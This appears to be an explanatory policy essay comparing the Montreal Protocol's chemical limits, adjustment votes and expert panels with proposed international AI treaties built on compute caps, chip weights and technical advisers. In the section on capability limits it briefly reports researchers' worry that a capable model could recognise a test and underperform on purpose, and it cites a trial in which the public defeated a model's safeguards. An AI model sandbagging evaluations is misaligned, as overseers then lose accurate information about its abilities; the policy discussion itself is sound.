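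The H100-equivalent works like an ODP for chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch chose 8-bit operations because it understands that the major laboratories now widely use them to train and run models.

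The annotated draft instead defines the unit by 16-bit speed, at 990 trillion operations a second, or by "total processing performance", which multiplies speed by the length in bits of the numbers being processed. The definitions usually give the same result, because most chips do twice as many operations a second when the numbers are half as long.

The draft's limit of sixteen applies to a cluster, meaning chips in the same place, chips joined by a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, or chips networked to work on a task together. Two standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would reach the limit, and a third would exceed it. A single rack of Nvidia's GB200 system, with 72 chips, would count as about 180 H100s.

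An owner might have 1,000 H200s and 1,000 GB300s. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and the GB300 belongs to Blackwell, the next generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's. The table's speed and memory figures come from *Chip Specifications* by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, and its last row uses a factor from Epoch.

| Basis for comparison | One H200 | One GB300 | Owner's total in H100-equivalents |
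|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3,500 |
| Total processing performance, with the GB300 working in 4 bits | 1.0 | 3.8 | 4,800 |
| Memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory) | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3,800 |
| Epoch's model of inference for AI agents | at least 1 | at least 8 | at least 9,000 |

The owner has the same 2,000 chips in every row, but the highest total is more than two and a half times the lowest. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains most of the difference. Calculation speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference. Connections between chips matter too.

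Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore compared chips with an index that includes memory and communication between chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself. Each request has a context of 262,000 tokens already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. On that workload the index rates a GB300 as equal to eight H200s. (An H200 is at least as good as an H100 for inference, hence the "at least" in the table.)

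The factor of eight is a modelled estimate, and in a test with the AI model Kimi K3 the GB300 achieved about half the throughput that the index predicted. In the best case, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* measured 55 times the performance of H100s on a GB200 rack, which is only 2.5 times as fast per chip on paper. IFP thinks Nvidia's claim of a thirtyfold advantage is also a best case, because it compares the newer chips at their best with the older ones at their worst. After adjusting for price, IFP finds the newer and older chips nearly equal for many inference workloads. A treaty would have to settle on one figure from this range, whereas the ODPs of the main CFCs all lay between 0.6 and 1.0.

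An owner could exploit a wrong weight. Under a limit based on 8-bit operations, a company could replace 2,500 H200s with 1,000 GB300s and report the same total. By Epoch's index, its capacity to run agents would more than triple. If one GB300 were really worth only four H200s, as the Kimi K3 test might suggest, capacity would still rise by more than half. Worldwide, capacity to run agents has already grown faster than 8-bit capacity without any treaty. According to Epoch's figures, as iXBT reports them, the 8-bit capacity of the world's stock grew 2.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Its capacity for agents grew 4.6 times, the figure in the title of Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026).

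Manufacturers can also design chips around the weights. The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China by their performance, and Nvidia responded with variants that fell within the rules. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three of them, the A800, the H800 and the H20. The US government banned exports of the first two to China in October 2023 and of the H20 in April 2025. The H20 was far slower than an H100 at calculation but could read its memory faster, so it was still good for inference.

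A treaty could handle this the way the ozone parties handled HFCs, by using a different weight for each harm. One limit would count operations per second and restrain training, and another would count memory bandwidth and restrain inference. Inference needs its own limit because developers can now make a finished model more capable by letting it reason longer about each question or by running many copies of it. A limit on training FLOP would not affect this. IFP expects larger pools of inference chips to allow deeper reasoning and more capable agents, and thinks they could speed up AI research. But the two limits would also fall on ordinary users, who need inference chips for harmless work.

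### Counting existing chips and new ones

Epoch estimates the number of chips from company accounts, analysts and news reports, and most of its estimates have a 90% confidence interval that spans a factor of about two. It is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its figures for Amazon's chips. A treaty with mandatory reporting should give more precise counts, but the present estimates are too rough to detect a country that exceeds a cap by, say, 20%.

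Existing estimates of AI compute are good enough to test the two-thirds rule. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an estimate from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. On these figures, the United States would satisfy a two-thirds rule alone, and the treaty could take effect without China. China's membership would be necessary only if the required share exceeded about 90%. A treaty that needs both countries would do better to list them by name as required members.

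New chips are easier to count than existing ones, but a limit on chip production would take effect more slowly than the limit on CFC production did. Factories and households used up CFCs and had to buy more, so a cut in production soon reduced use. Chips keep working for years, so if every chip factory stopped tomorrow, owners could still train and run models on the chips they already have.

The timing of a limit matters because the stock of AI chips is growing quickly. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. About two-thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was therefore less than a year old. A production limit would have prevented most of this growth if it had started at the beginning of 2025, but not if it had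 started a year later. It would also have had to cover every manufacturer, including Chinese ones, or buyers would have moved to those left out.

### The objection that compute is only an input

The main objection to counting compute is that it is only an indicator of danger, whereas CFCs themselves damage the ozone layer. A model's abilities also depend on training methods, data and staff skill, so two developers using the same amount of compute can produce models with very different abilities.

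This objection is sound, but it exaggerates the contrast. The Protocol doesn't measure gas escaping into the air, the direct cause of ozone loss, either. Much of that gas leaked from refrigerators and foam years after manufacture, and no government could have measured the leaks from millions of appliances. The parties counted what factories produced and what crossed borders because they could measure those amounts. For HFC-23, which factories mostly generate as an unwanted by-product, Article 3 requires parties to count emissions at each facility instead.

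Counts of AI chips or training compute follow the harm less closely than counts of CFCs do. Nearly every tonne of CFC that a factory made would eventually reach the air unless someone destroyed it. Most AI chips will never help to train a dangerous model, and Epoch finds that the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute. A general limit on chips would therefore restrict much activity that carries no such risk. A limit on training FLOP would be more selective, but developers could get around it through distillation or longer reasoning.

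The case for compute is mainly practical. Inspectors can count chips, and a site with thousands of chips uses enough electricity for others to notice. The supply is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of global AI compute capacity. IFP estimated that China would produce only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, measured by capacity. However, this concentration may not last. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would raise its output of processors for Huawei 2.75 times during 2026, though from a low base.

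Another advantage of compute is that a regulator can know it before a model exists. Testers can examine a model only after at least some training, when its developer may already have copied it or lost control of it.

These points suggest that compute is better for deciding which projects deserve scrutiny than for measuring how dangerous a given project is. The EU law uses it to decide what to scrutinise, as does the draft agreement with its 10²² threshold. But the draft agreement's 10²⁴ threshold treats scale alone as grounds for a ban. That makes sense if, like Scher and colleagues, one does not trust testing to show how dangerous a model is. Readers who think a catastrophe is less likely will find the ban hard to justify for, say, a large model that only predicts the weather. The annotated draft allows its governing council to exempt such systems.

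### Limits on capabilities instead

A treaty could instead limit what a model can do, however its developer made it. Some companies already set capability thresholds for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, requires stronger safeguards once a model could meaningfully help someone with only basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon. Among the treaty proposals, the one by Cass-Beggs and colleagues comes closest to this approach, since its safety protocol would sort models by level of risk.

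Such a threshold would catch a distilled model, and also a model that reasons for longer if testers gave it enough time. It would also exempt large models that are harmless. Its weakness is that capabilities are hard to measure. Testers have to decide what counts as meaningful help and then show that a model cannot provide it. If a model fails a test, that proves little, because a better prompt, additional tools or a few weeks of post-training may bring out the ability. Developers have a commercial reason not to test thoroughly, and some researchers worry that a capable model could recognise a test and do badly on purpose.

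States might also find capability tests harder to accept than chip counts. Two governments that distrust each other can agree on the number of chips in a building, but each could dispute the other's interpretation of a test result. Foreign testers would need access to the model itself, and a result that showed how to build a weapon would be dangerous to share.

Both existing texts combine the two approaches. In the EU, compute creates a presumption that evidence about the model can overturn. Under the annotated draft, an international agency may order a pause in a training run below the banned compute level if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and the run resumes when the agency considers it safe. The EU's version would be easier to start with, because governments could agree on the compute figure while the tests were still poor, then give the tests more weight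 as they improved.

The Montreal formula would not fit capability limits, though, because it adds quantities together and compares the total with a national quota. A country can add tonnes of CFC-11 to tonnes of CFC-113, and it can add H200s to GB300s if it accepts the weights, but it cannot add one model's biology score to another's hacking score. Capability limits would have to apply to each model separately, as a ban or a set of conditions. Ozone parties could choose which uses to give up within a group of substances, but parties to an AI treaty would have that freedom only under the part that counted chips or FLOP.

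## How could limits be tightened or relaxed as AI changes?

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change an existing limit, and the new limit binds all of them without another ratification. Within five years, they had used this power to replace a required 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out. An AI treaty would probably need a faster procedure, because better training methods make a fixed compute limit less effective every year. It would also need a rule for relaxing the limit, for which the ozone treaty is a much less useful model.

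### Adjustments and amendments

Paragraph 9 of UNEP's *Article 2* sets out the procedure for an adjustment, which changes the weights or limits of chemicals that the Protocol already covers. It has four steps:

1. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
2. The parties consider the proposal in light of their expert panels' assessments and make every effort to reach consensus.
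3. If they fail, they may vote. The proposal needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries (the Article 5 parties) and a majority of the others.
4. The UN Secretary-General notifies the parties of the decision. It binds all of them six months later, unless they chose another date.

Suppose 150 parties vote, 110 developing countries and 40 developed ones. A proposal backed by all the developing countries but only 15 developed ones fails despite having 125 votes. A proposal backed by all 40 developed countries still needs 60 developing countries to reach two-thirds.

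The 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 2* favoured the heaviest users of CFCs by requiring a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. The London Amendment, printed in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), replaced that consumption condition with the double majority. The parties have so far adopted their adjustments by consensus, so they have not needed to vote under either rule.

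Adding a chemical to the treaty takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991). The amendment took effect 17 months later, on 10 August 1992. Some states take far longer to ratify. Almost ten years after governments agreed the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, more than 20 countries are still outside it, according to an October 2026 opinion piece in The New Indian Express.

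If an AI treaty originally limited only training compute, its members could lower that limit by adjustment but would need an amendment to add one on inference. Governments could avoid the delay of an amendment by including both limits from the start, with a generous limit on inference that they could tighten later.

### The CFC schedule, 1987 to 1992

The parties tightened the CFC limits twice by adjustment. The table gives each version's limit on a developed country's consumption, as a percentage of the country's 1986 level. The later figures come from UNEP's *Annex I* (1990) and *Annex I* (1992).

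| Year | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Over the seven years from 1994 to 2000, the Montreal schedule would have allowed a developed country to use a total of 4.85 times its 1986 consumption. The London schedule would have allowed 2.45 times, and the Copenhagen schedule allowed 0.5 times, apart from uses the parties agreed were essential.

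The London schedule was looser than the original at first, because it dropped the 20% cut due in July 1993. It also committed the parties to a review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". At that review, in Copenhagen, they brought the phase-out forward by four years. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the Copenhagen adjustments bound every party from 22 September 1993, a little over three months before the 25% limit began.

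UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists the adjustments the parties made at seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. That pace suited chemicals whose effect on ozone did not change between meetings.

### How fast a fixed training limit weakens

A developer with better algorithms or data can train an equally capable model with less compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fixed cap on training compute allows nine times as much effective compute after two years. With a sixfold gain each year, it allows 36 times as much.

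The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They analysed more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, usually rounded to three. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, or a gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, so it leaves out gains from later stages.

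Aaron Scher of MIRI, who co-wrote the 2025 draft agreement, gave a much higher estimate in a 2025 post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Using models from 2023 to 2025 and including post-training, Scher estimated a gain of 16 to 60 times a year. The post measures how quickly later developers can match a level others have already reached. Scher warned that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes. Developers who are catching up can learn from the outputs of stronger models, so the rate might fall if a treaty stopped anyone from training stronger ones.

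The table applies these rates to the draft agreement's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the fixed cap is worth after two years | Cap that would offset the gain after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3 times as much | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 36 times | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 16 times | 256 times | 3.9 × 10²¹ |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

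At the highest rate, a lower cap would soon become impractical. Sixteen H100s, which the draft lets anyone own without monitoring, can perform 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations in about five hours at full speed. This is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms.

The ozone procedure would be slow even if AI training efficiency only tripled each year. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018) reports that the parties adopted an adjustment on 9 November 2018, the UN notified them on 21 December, and it took effect on 21 June 2019. Including the six months' notice required before the meeting, the process takes more than 13 months from proposal to new limit. If researchers published a better training method just after the deadline for proposals, members would have to wait up to another year. By the time a new limit took effect, the old cap would allow about ten times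 as much effective compute as when the method appeared.

If the ozone parties failed to agree, the existing CFC limits stayed as strict as before, but an AI treaty's cap would become looser each year that its members failed to agree. A government that wanted weaker limits could therefore get them by blocking every proposal.

A treaty could reverse this by including a falling cap, as the ozone treaty did with CFCs. A cap that fell by two-thirds each year would offset threefold annual progress, and members could adjust the rate when better estimates arrived. But governments would be committing to a schedule based on a disputed estimate, and if progress were slower than assumed, the cap would rule out more and more harmless training.

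### Who could move an AI threshold

Scher and colleagues propose thresholds that members could change during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect. They limit the Executive Council to the United States and China at first so that the rules can change quickly. The council needs unanimity, so the two governments could act within days if they agreed, but either could block a cut. Other members would have no vote unless the council admitted them. The arrangement has little in common with the ozone procedure except that limits can be revised.

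The European Union already has a quicker procedure for changing its own threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technological changes such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the change through a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. An objection from either stops the change. If neither objects, the new threshold binds all 27 member states without ratification.

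This procedure comes from ordinary EU law and has no link to the ozone treaty. It works because member states had already given the Commission powers that no world body has over the United States or China. The EU threshold also matters less than a ban would, because crossing it only triggers extra duties.

### Rules for loosening

The ozone parties can also use adjustments to relax limits, as they did in 2018 for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the milder ozone-depleting gases that replaced CFCs in many uses. Developed countries were due to end nearly all use of HCFCs in 2020, keeping only a small allowance for servicing existing refrigerators and air conditioners. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* extended the allowance to fire-fighting equipment, solvents for making rocket engines and sprays for treating burns. It also let the parties exempt other uses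 as essential. UNEP's *Decision XXX/2* cites a report by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel that found a continuing need for HCFCs in some of these uses.

Under the Montreal Protocol's 1987 text, the 50% cut due in 1998 would apply unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to cancel it, which they never did.

These were exceptions in a treaty meant to eventually eliminate the chemicals. Many AI proposals would keep limits only until developers can build more powerful systems safely, so members would need a way to decide when that was possible. Finke's paper is the main attempt to provide one.

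Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a cap by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the condition shows whether the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it without reducing them.
- **Sovereignty:** a state has a plausible way out if its own assessment changes.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether members have met the condition.
- **Precedent:** earlier treaties have used a similar condition successfully.

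The list follows Finke's order of importance. It assumes that governments regard AI as comparable in danger to nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic benefits from it. If governments were less worried, they would give more weight to sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Finke grades seven conditions as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
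|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members specify later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

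The medium accuracy grade for an absence of incidents seems too high. As Finke notes, an incident-free period under strict limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately.

Only progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to withstand AI's effects, gets a high grade for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. An expert council could estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the cap, but governments might weigh the risks differently. The treaty could instead require developers to pass specific tests. Finke cites a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but several people did within five days when the developer opened the challenge to the public.

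Finke therefore recommends leaving the conditions to the new organisation, which would propose them within five years. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. Finke would still require the parties to agree to the proposals, because some are likely to worry about AI much more than others and the organisation might otherwise impose conditions that are too strict or too lax. If full agreement looked unlikely, the treaty could name a smaller group whose consent would be enough.

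This design favours looser limits, partly because the agreement lapses if the parties neither accept the conditions nor extend it. A government that wanted to be free of the cap could reject every proposal and then refuse the extension. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the 50% cut went ahead unless a large majority stopped it. An AI treaty could copy that rule by keeping the cap in force until members agreed on conditions for raising it, though states might then hesitate to join.

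The length of the wait between changes to the cap also matters. If progress tripled effective compute each year, a cap that stayed fixed for five years would allow 243 times as much effective compute by the end. Finke accepts that algorithms and data would keep improving under the cap, but describes only increases in it. The organisation would also need the power to propose cuts.

### Would major powers accept a binding vote?

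A government may accept a compute cap and still refuse to let other countries change it. The United States and China would be voting on a technology with military uses, and President Trump has already rejected any global control of it. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted binding votes when they joined the Montreal Protocol under its original voting rule. But those votes concerned refrigerants and spray cans, and the rule gave weight to consumption, which protected the largest users.

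Neither of the ozone treaty's voting rules would protect both the United States and China. If the 1987 rule counted AI compute instead of CFC consumption, the United States could block any change alone because it has about 72% of the world's AI compute, but China, with about 10%, could not. Under the London rule, if the two countries were in a group of ten states with many chips, the other eight could outvote them within it. A treaty that needed both countries would probably have to give each a veto, as the draft agreement does, or require consensus among all the main chip-holding states.

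If members could veto changes, the cap would weaken whenever they disagreed, unless it fell by default. Governments might accept voting more easily if the treaty limited how far a vote could move the cap. For example, national parliaments might approve a range from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP when they ratified the treaty. Members could then adjust the cap within that range, but would need an amendment to go outside it. Lowering the cap from the top of the range to the bottom could hold effective compute steady for about four years if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, or about two and a half years if it rose sixfold. The London Amendment needed just over two years to take effect, so at the faster rate members of an AI treaty might have to begin negotiating a new range almost as soon as the first one applied.

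## Who would supply the technical judgement?

A government voting on a compute cap would want to know how fast training methods were improving, and published estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. Ozone negotiators get figures of this kind from expert panels that the Montreal Protocol requires them to convene. Several bodies summarise AI research or test models, but none answers questions from the members of a treaty. States could set up such a body, modelled on the ozone panels, but it would need paid staff, access to companies' models and the ability to answer much faster than those panels do.

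### Three panels

Article 6 of the Protocol requires the parties to assess their control measures at least every four years, starting in 1990, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report. There are now three panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel tracks the ozone layer and the gases that affect it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what ultraviolet light does to people, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) works out how industries can manage without the controlled chemicals, and at what cost.

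The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) works all year round. Sollberger, Chasek and colleagues (2025), in *Summary of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, report that it has more than 150 unpaid experts and produces up to 18 reports a year. Most of the experts sit on five technical committees, which cover foams; fire suppression; methyl bromide; medical uses and chemicals; and refrigeration and air conditioning. Much of their work responds to numbered decisions of the parties. The slides for TEAP's *2026 Progress Report* (2026) list the relevant decision beside each part of the first volume.

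The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the best-known body of scientific advisers to governments, reviews published research in cycles of five to seven years. Governments approve its summary line by line, and its authors do not recommend policies. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) includes engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals, and governments do not edit its reports. Its members also attend the negotiations. At the parties' meeting in Nairobi in November 2025, many negotiating groups began by asking them questions.

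Parties often ask TEAP whether a substitute works. Halon 1301, for example, puts out fires in aircraft engines and cargo holds. In July 2025 TEAP's fire committee told the parties that there was no certified alternative, and that one would take at least three or four years to reach use even if testing resumed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *47th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2025). A year later the committee estimated that supplies would run out in 2035, give or take four years, although aircraft now in production will rely on halon for at least 50 years. According to the Ozone Secretariat's draft record of the 2026 discussion, a panel member explained that there was only one serious alternative, and that the aviation industry would not pay to develop it fully while new regulations might prevent its use. Experts who reviewed only published chemistry might have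 missed that commercial obstacle.

### One question, from request to decision

Every three years the parties decide how much to put into the Multilateral Fund, and they ask TEAP to estimate how much is needed. Work on their latest request began in July 2025 at the Open-ended Working Group, the mid-year meeting that prepares decisions, where delegates argued over whether to start from a new Canadian draft or from the previous request.

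The parties adopted the request in Nairobi that November. As Sollberger and colleagues report, TEAP had to estimate what countries needed to comply, draw on past costs and publish its calculations. Some delegates also wanted TEAP to cost digital tools for servicing refrigerators. Its members warned that they could not cost such a complex matter without enough information, so the parties asked TEAP only to take the tools into account.

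TEAP's task force reported in May 2026 that the fund would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion for 2027–2029. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) describes a week of questions about this estimate in July. When Japan questioned the assumption that 19 developing countries outside the Kigali Amendment would all ratify it, TEAP members accepted that this was optimistic. The United States, Canada, Japan and the European Union wanted estimates based on countries' actual consumption, but TEAP members replied that the parties had instructed them to use official baselines. China, Indonesia and others wanted the parties to fund whatever needs TEAP identified. The parties then gave the task force further assumptions to test.

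By the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, TEAP's estimate of the funding needed had come down to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a news story written during the talks. The parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to a second allAfrica story, also titled *Rwanda*. The agreed total is a little over half of TEAP's lowest figure. Three years earlier, the parties had followed TEAP's advice closely, approving just under $1 billion after it estimated a need of about that size.

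TEAP's estimates therefore inform the parties' decisions without determining them. The large carry-over somewhat supports the donors' complaint that the previous estimate was too high. TEAP could still show the parties which assumptions produced the higher figures, which helped them argue about specific numbers. The process took 16 months from the first draft of the question and a year from the formal request.

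### Did the committees drive the phase-out?

The political scientists Charles Sabel and David Victor think this style of problem-solving explains much of the treaty's success, according to an International Science Council summary of their book *Fixing the Climate*. The negotiators agreed on little at first and wrote few details into the treaty. Chemical companies and local regulators then had to find solutions together, and regular monitoring showed which experiments had worked. Sabel and Victor call this experimentalist governance, and argue that diplomacy mostly follows and supports such practical work.

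TEAP's committees suited this approach because they divided the phase-out by industry. People who cleaned circuit boards, for instance, could judge whether a factory could do without the solvent CFC-113. In 1989 AT&T, Northern Telecom and other large users of the solvent also formed their own cooperative to share alternatives, including with competitors.

The committees' contribution is hard to isolate because other parts of the treaty were working at the same time. The International Science Council also credits the fund, the trade restrictions, the small number of producers and the profits that companies expected from substitutes. Third Bit gives most of the credit to the fund. Sabel and Victor's account also depends on companies having a reason to take part, and the phase-out dates gave them one because they couldn't go on using CFCs for long. Electronics companies gave away little by sharing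 their cleaning methods, because they bought solvents and didn't sell them. Their argument best explains how industries found replacements once governments had committed to phasing out the old chemicals.

### Conflicts of interest and overwork

An expert who knows a refrigerant well has often worked for a company that makes or uses it, which can raise concerns about bias. The parties adopted rules on disclosing interests in 2012, but the concerns persist. In Nairobi, Kuwait warned of conflicts of interest and bias in the task force that would estimate the fund's needs. Four months earlier, Kuwait had suggested adding someone from the fund's secretariat to the task force, and the United States had questioned whether that would be proper.

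TEAP's organisation has caused more dispute. In 2025 the parties discussed whether to keep its largest committee, which covers medical uses and chemicals, as one committee with formal subgroups and a fourth co-chair, or split it into two committees with two co-chairs each. They postponed the decision in Nairobi and again in July 2026, when Britain pointed out that they had been discussing TEAP's organisation since their 22nd meeting, in 2010. TEAP members admitted that asking the committees themselves whether they needed restructuring may have introduced bias.

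The underlying problem is that volunteers have too much work. TEAP meets online at least once a month and in person three times a year, and the parties keep adding subjects. The secretariat regularly pays travel costs only for experts from developing countries, so experts from richer countries depend on their governments or employers. Kenya complained that too few members came from Africa. Some current members will probably leave after they finish the 2026 assessment, and one delegate in Nairobi worried about "collective burnout" in the panels and the secretariat.

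### The bodies that advise on AI

Three international efforts already collect or produce technical evidence on AI. None is based on the ozone panels.

| | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | *International AI Safety Report* | International network of AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | UN General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, November 2023 | Launched in San Francisco, November 2024 |
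| Members | 40 experts serving three-year terms in a personal capacity | More than 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | Government bodies from ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China |
| Mandate | Summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, excluding military uses | Summarise evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and on ways to manage them | Develop shared methods for testing advanced models |
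| Output | A yearly report that makes no policy recommendations | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between them | Joint test exercises and guidance on methods |
| Independence | Members act for themselves, but the General Assembly appoints them | The writers control the content, and the British government hosts the secretariat | The institutes belong to their governments |

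The UN panel's purpose is to build a shared evidence base, according to the newsletter Regroup Playbook. The resolution made the panel's first report due by the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to every country, in Geneva in July 2026. The United States was one of only two countries that voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. This is a poor start, because the United States has the most AI compute and would need to accept the panel's evidence.

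The *International AI Safety Report* goes into more technical detail, and updates to it began appearing in late 2025 because a yearly edition could not keep up with the field. Both projects resemble the IPCC more than TEAP, because they describe the state of knowledge for governments in general and leave them to decide what matters.

The institutes come closest to TEAP's work, since they employ engineers who test real models, often before release. But each answers to its own government and usually relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. In late 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that fits its work on methods.

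None of these bodies answers specific questions from the members of an agreement, by a set date, about whether a particular method works and what it would cost. There is no AI treaty whose members could ask, but some plans for AI governance also leave out this role. For example, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists an authoritative platform for knowledge about AI's capabilities and their effects as the first function of governance. Such a platform could do its job well without ever reviewing a safeguard or a request for an exemption.

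### What an AI panel would have to answer

The earlier sections suggest four kinds of question for a technical panel under an AI treaty:

- **Thresholds:** How much less compute does a given capability need than it did last year, and how far would the cap have to fall to offset the change?
- **Chip weights:** How many H100-equivalents is a new chip worth for training, and how many for inference?
- **Safeguards:** Does a particular method stop a model from helping to make a weapon, how much effort does it take to defeat, and what does it cost the developer?
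- **Exemptions:** Does an applicant really need a training run above the cap, or would a smaller one do?

TEAP already handles a question much like the one on safeguards. Canada submitted a patented machine that destroys unwanted refrigerants with very hot steam. The chemicals committee found it similar to machines the parties had approved, but different enough to need its own entry on the approved list. Canada told the July 2026 meeting that the machine destroyed well over 99.99% of the gases considered, and the parties sent a draft approval to Kigali.

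An AI panel could keep a list of approved safeguards in the same way, but its approvals would be less durable than those for refrigerants, because people who want to misuse a model keep looking for new ways past its protections. The safeguard in the trial that Finke cites stopped the testers but not the public. Each approval would need an expiry date, and the panel would need to be able to suspend it immediately.

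### Knowledge that companies keep secret

A few AI companies hold much of the knowledge needed to answer these questions. The ozone experts also relied on industry, but a large number of companies used CFCs, and many of them wanted to find substitutes. AI companies compete on the training methods that a panel would need to study to set a cap. They might be more willing to discuss safeguards because, as with the electronics companies' solvents, a rival gains little by copying them. A panel would therefore probably get good information on safeguards sooner than on thresholds.

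The Vienna Convention's rule on combining confidential figures would not protect AI companies very well, because there are so few of them. If two companies reported their training efficiency and the panel published the average, each could work out the other's figure exactly. With three companies, each could work out the average of its two rivals' figures. The panel could instead keep individual figures within a small permanent staff and publish only a recommended cap, but governments would then have to trust a number they could not check.

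Ozone experts can also check official reports against atmospheric measurements. In 2023, emissions of the greenhouse gas HFC-23 calculated from these measurements exceeded the reported and estimated total by 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes. The scientific panel attributed 30–50% of the unexplained emissions to eastern China. Parties still refused to name the region in their Nairobi decision, and the cause remains unknown after years of updated reports, but nobody could hide the discrepancy. An AI panel might find clues in electricity use and chip sales, but it would have no equivalent of atmospheric measurements to reveal secret training runs or a model's hidden abilities.

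According to Regroup Playbook, frontier laboratories now give some independent evaluators the same access to models as laboratory staff. Most outside testers have had less access, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it chooses. Regroup Playbook also raises the question of who would evaluate the evaluators. A treaty could address this by letting the panel, rather than the company, choose and pay the evaluators.

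### Evidence that ages within months

TEAP's answers usually stay useful for years because aircraft and refrigerators change slowly, but measurements of AI can become outdated before a panel finishes its report. In METR's January 2026 table of time horizons, the best model managed tasks of about five hours. By May, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached the 16-hour ceiling of METR's tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

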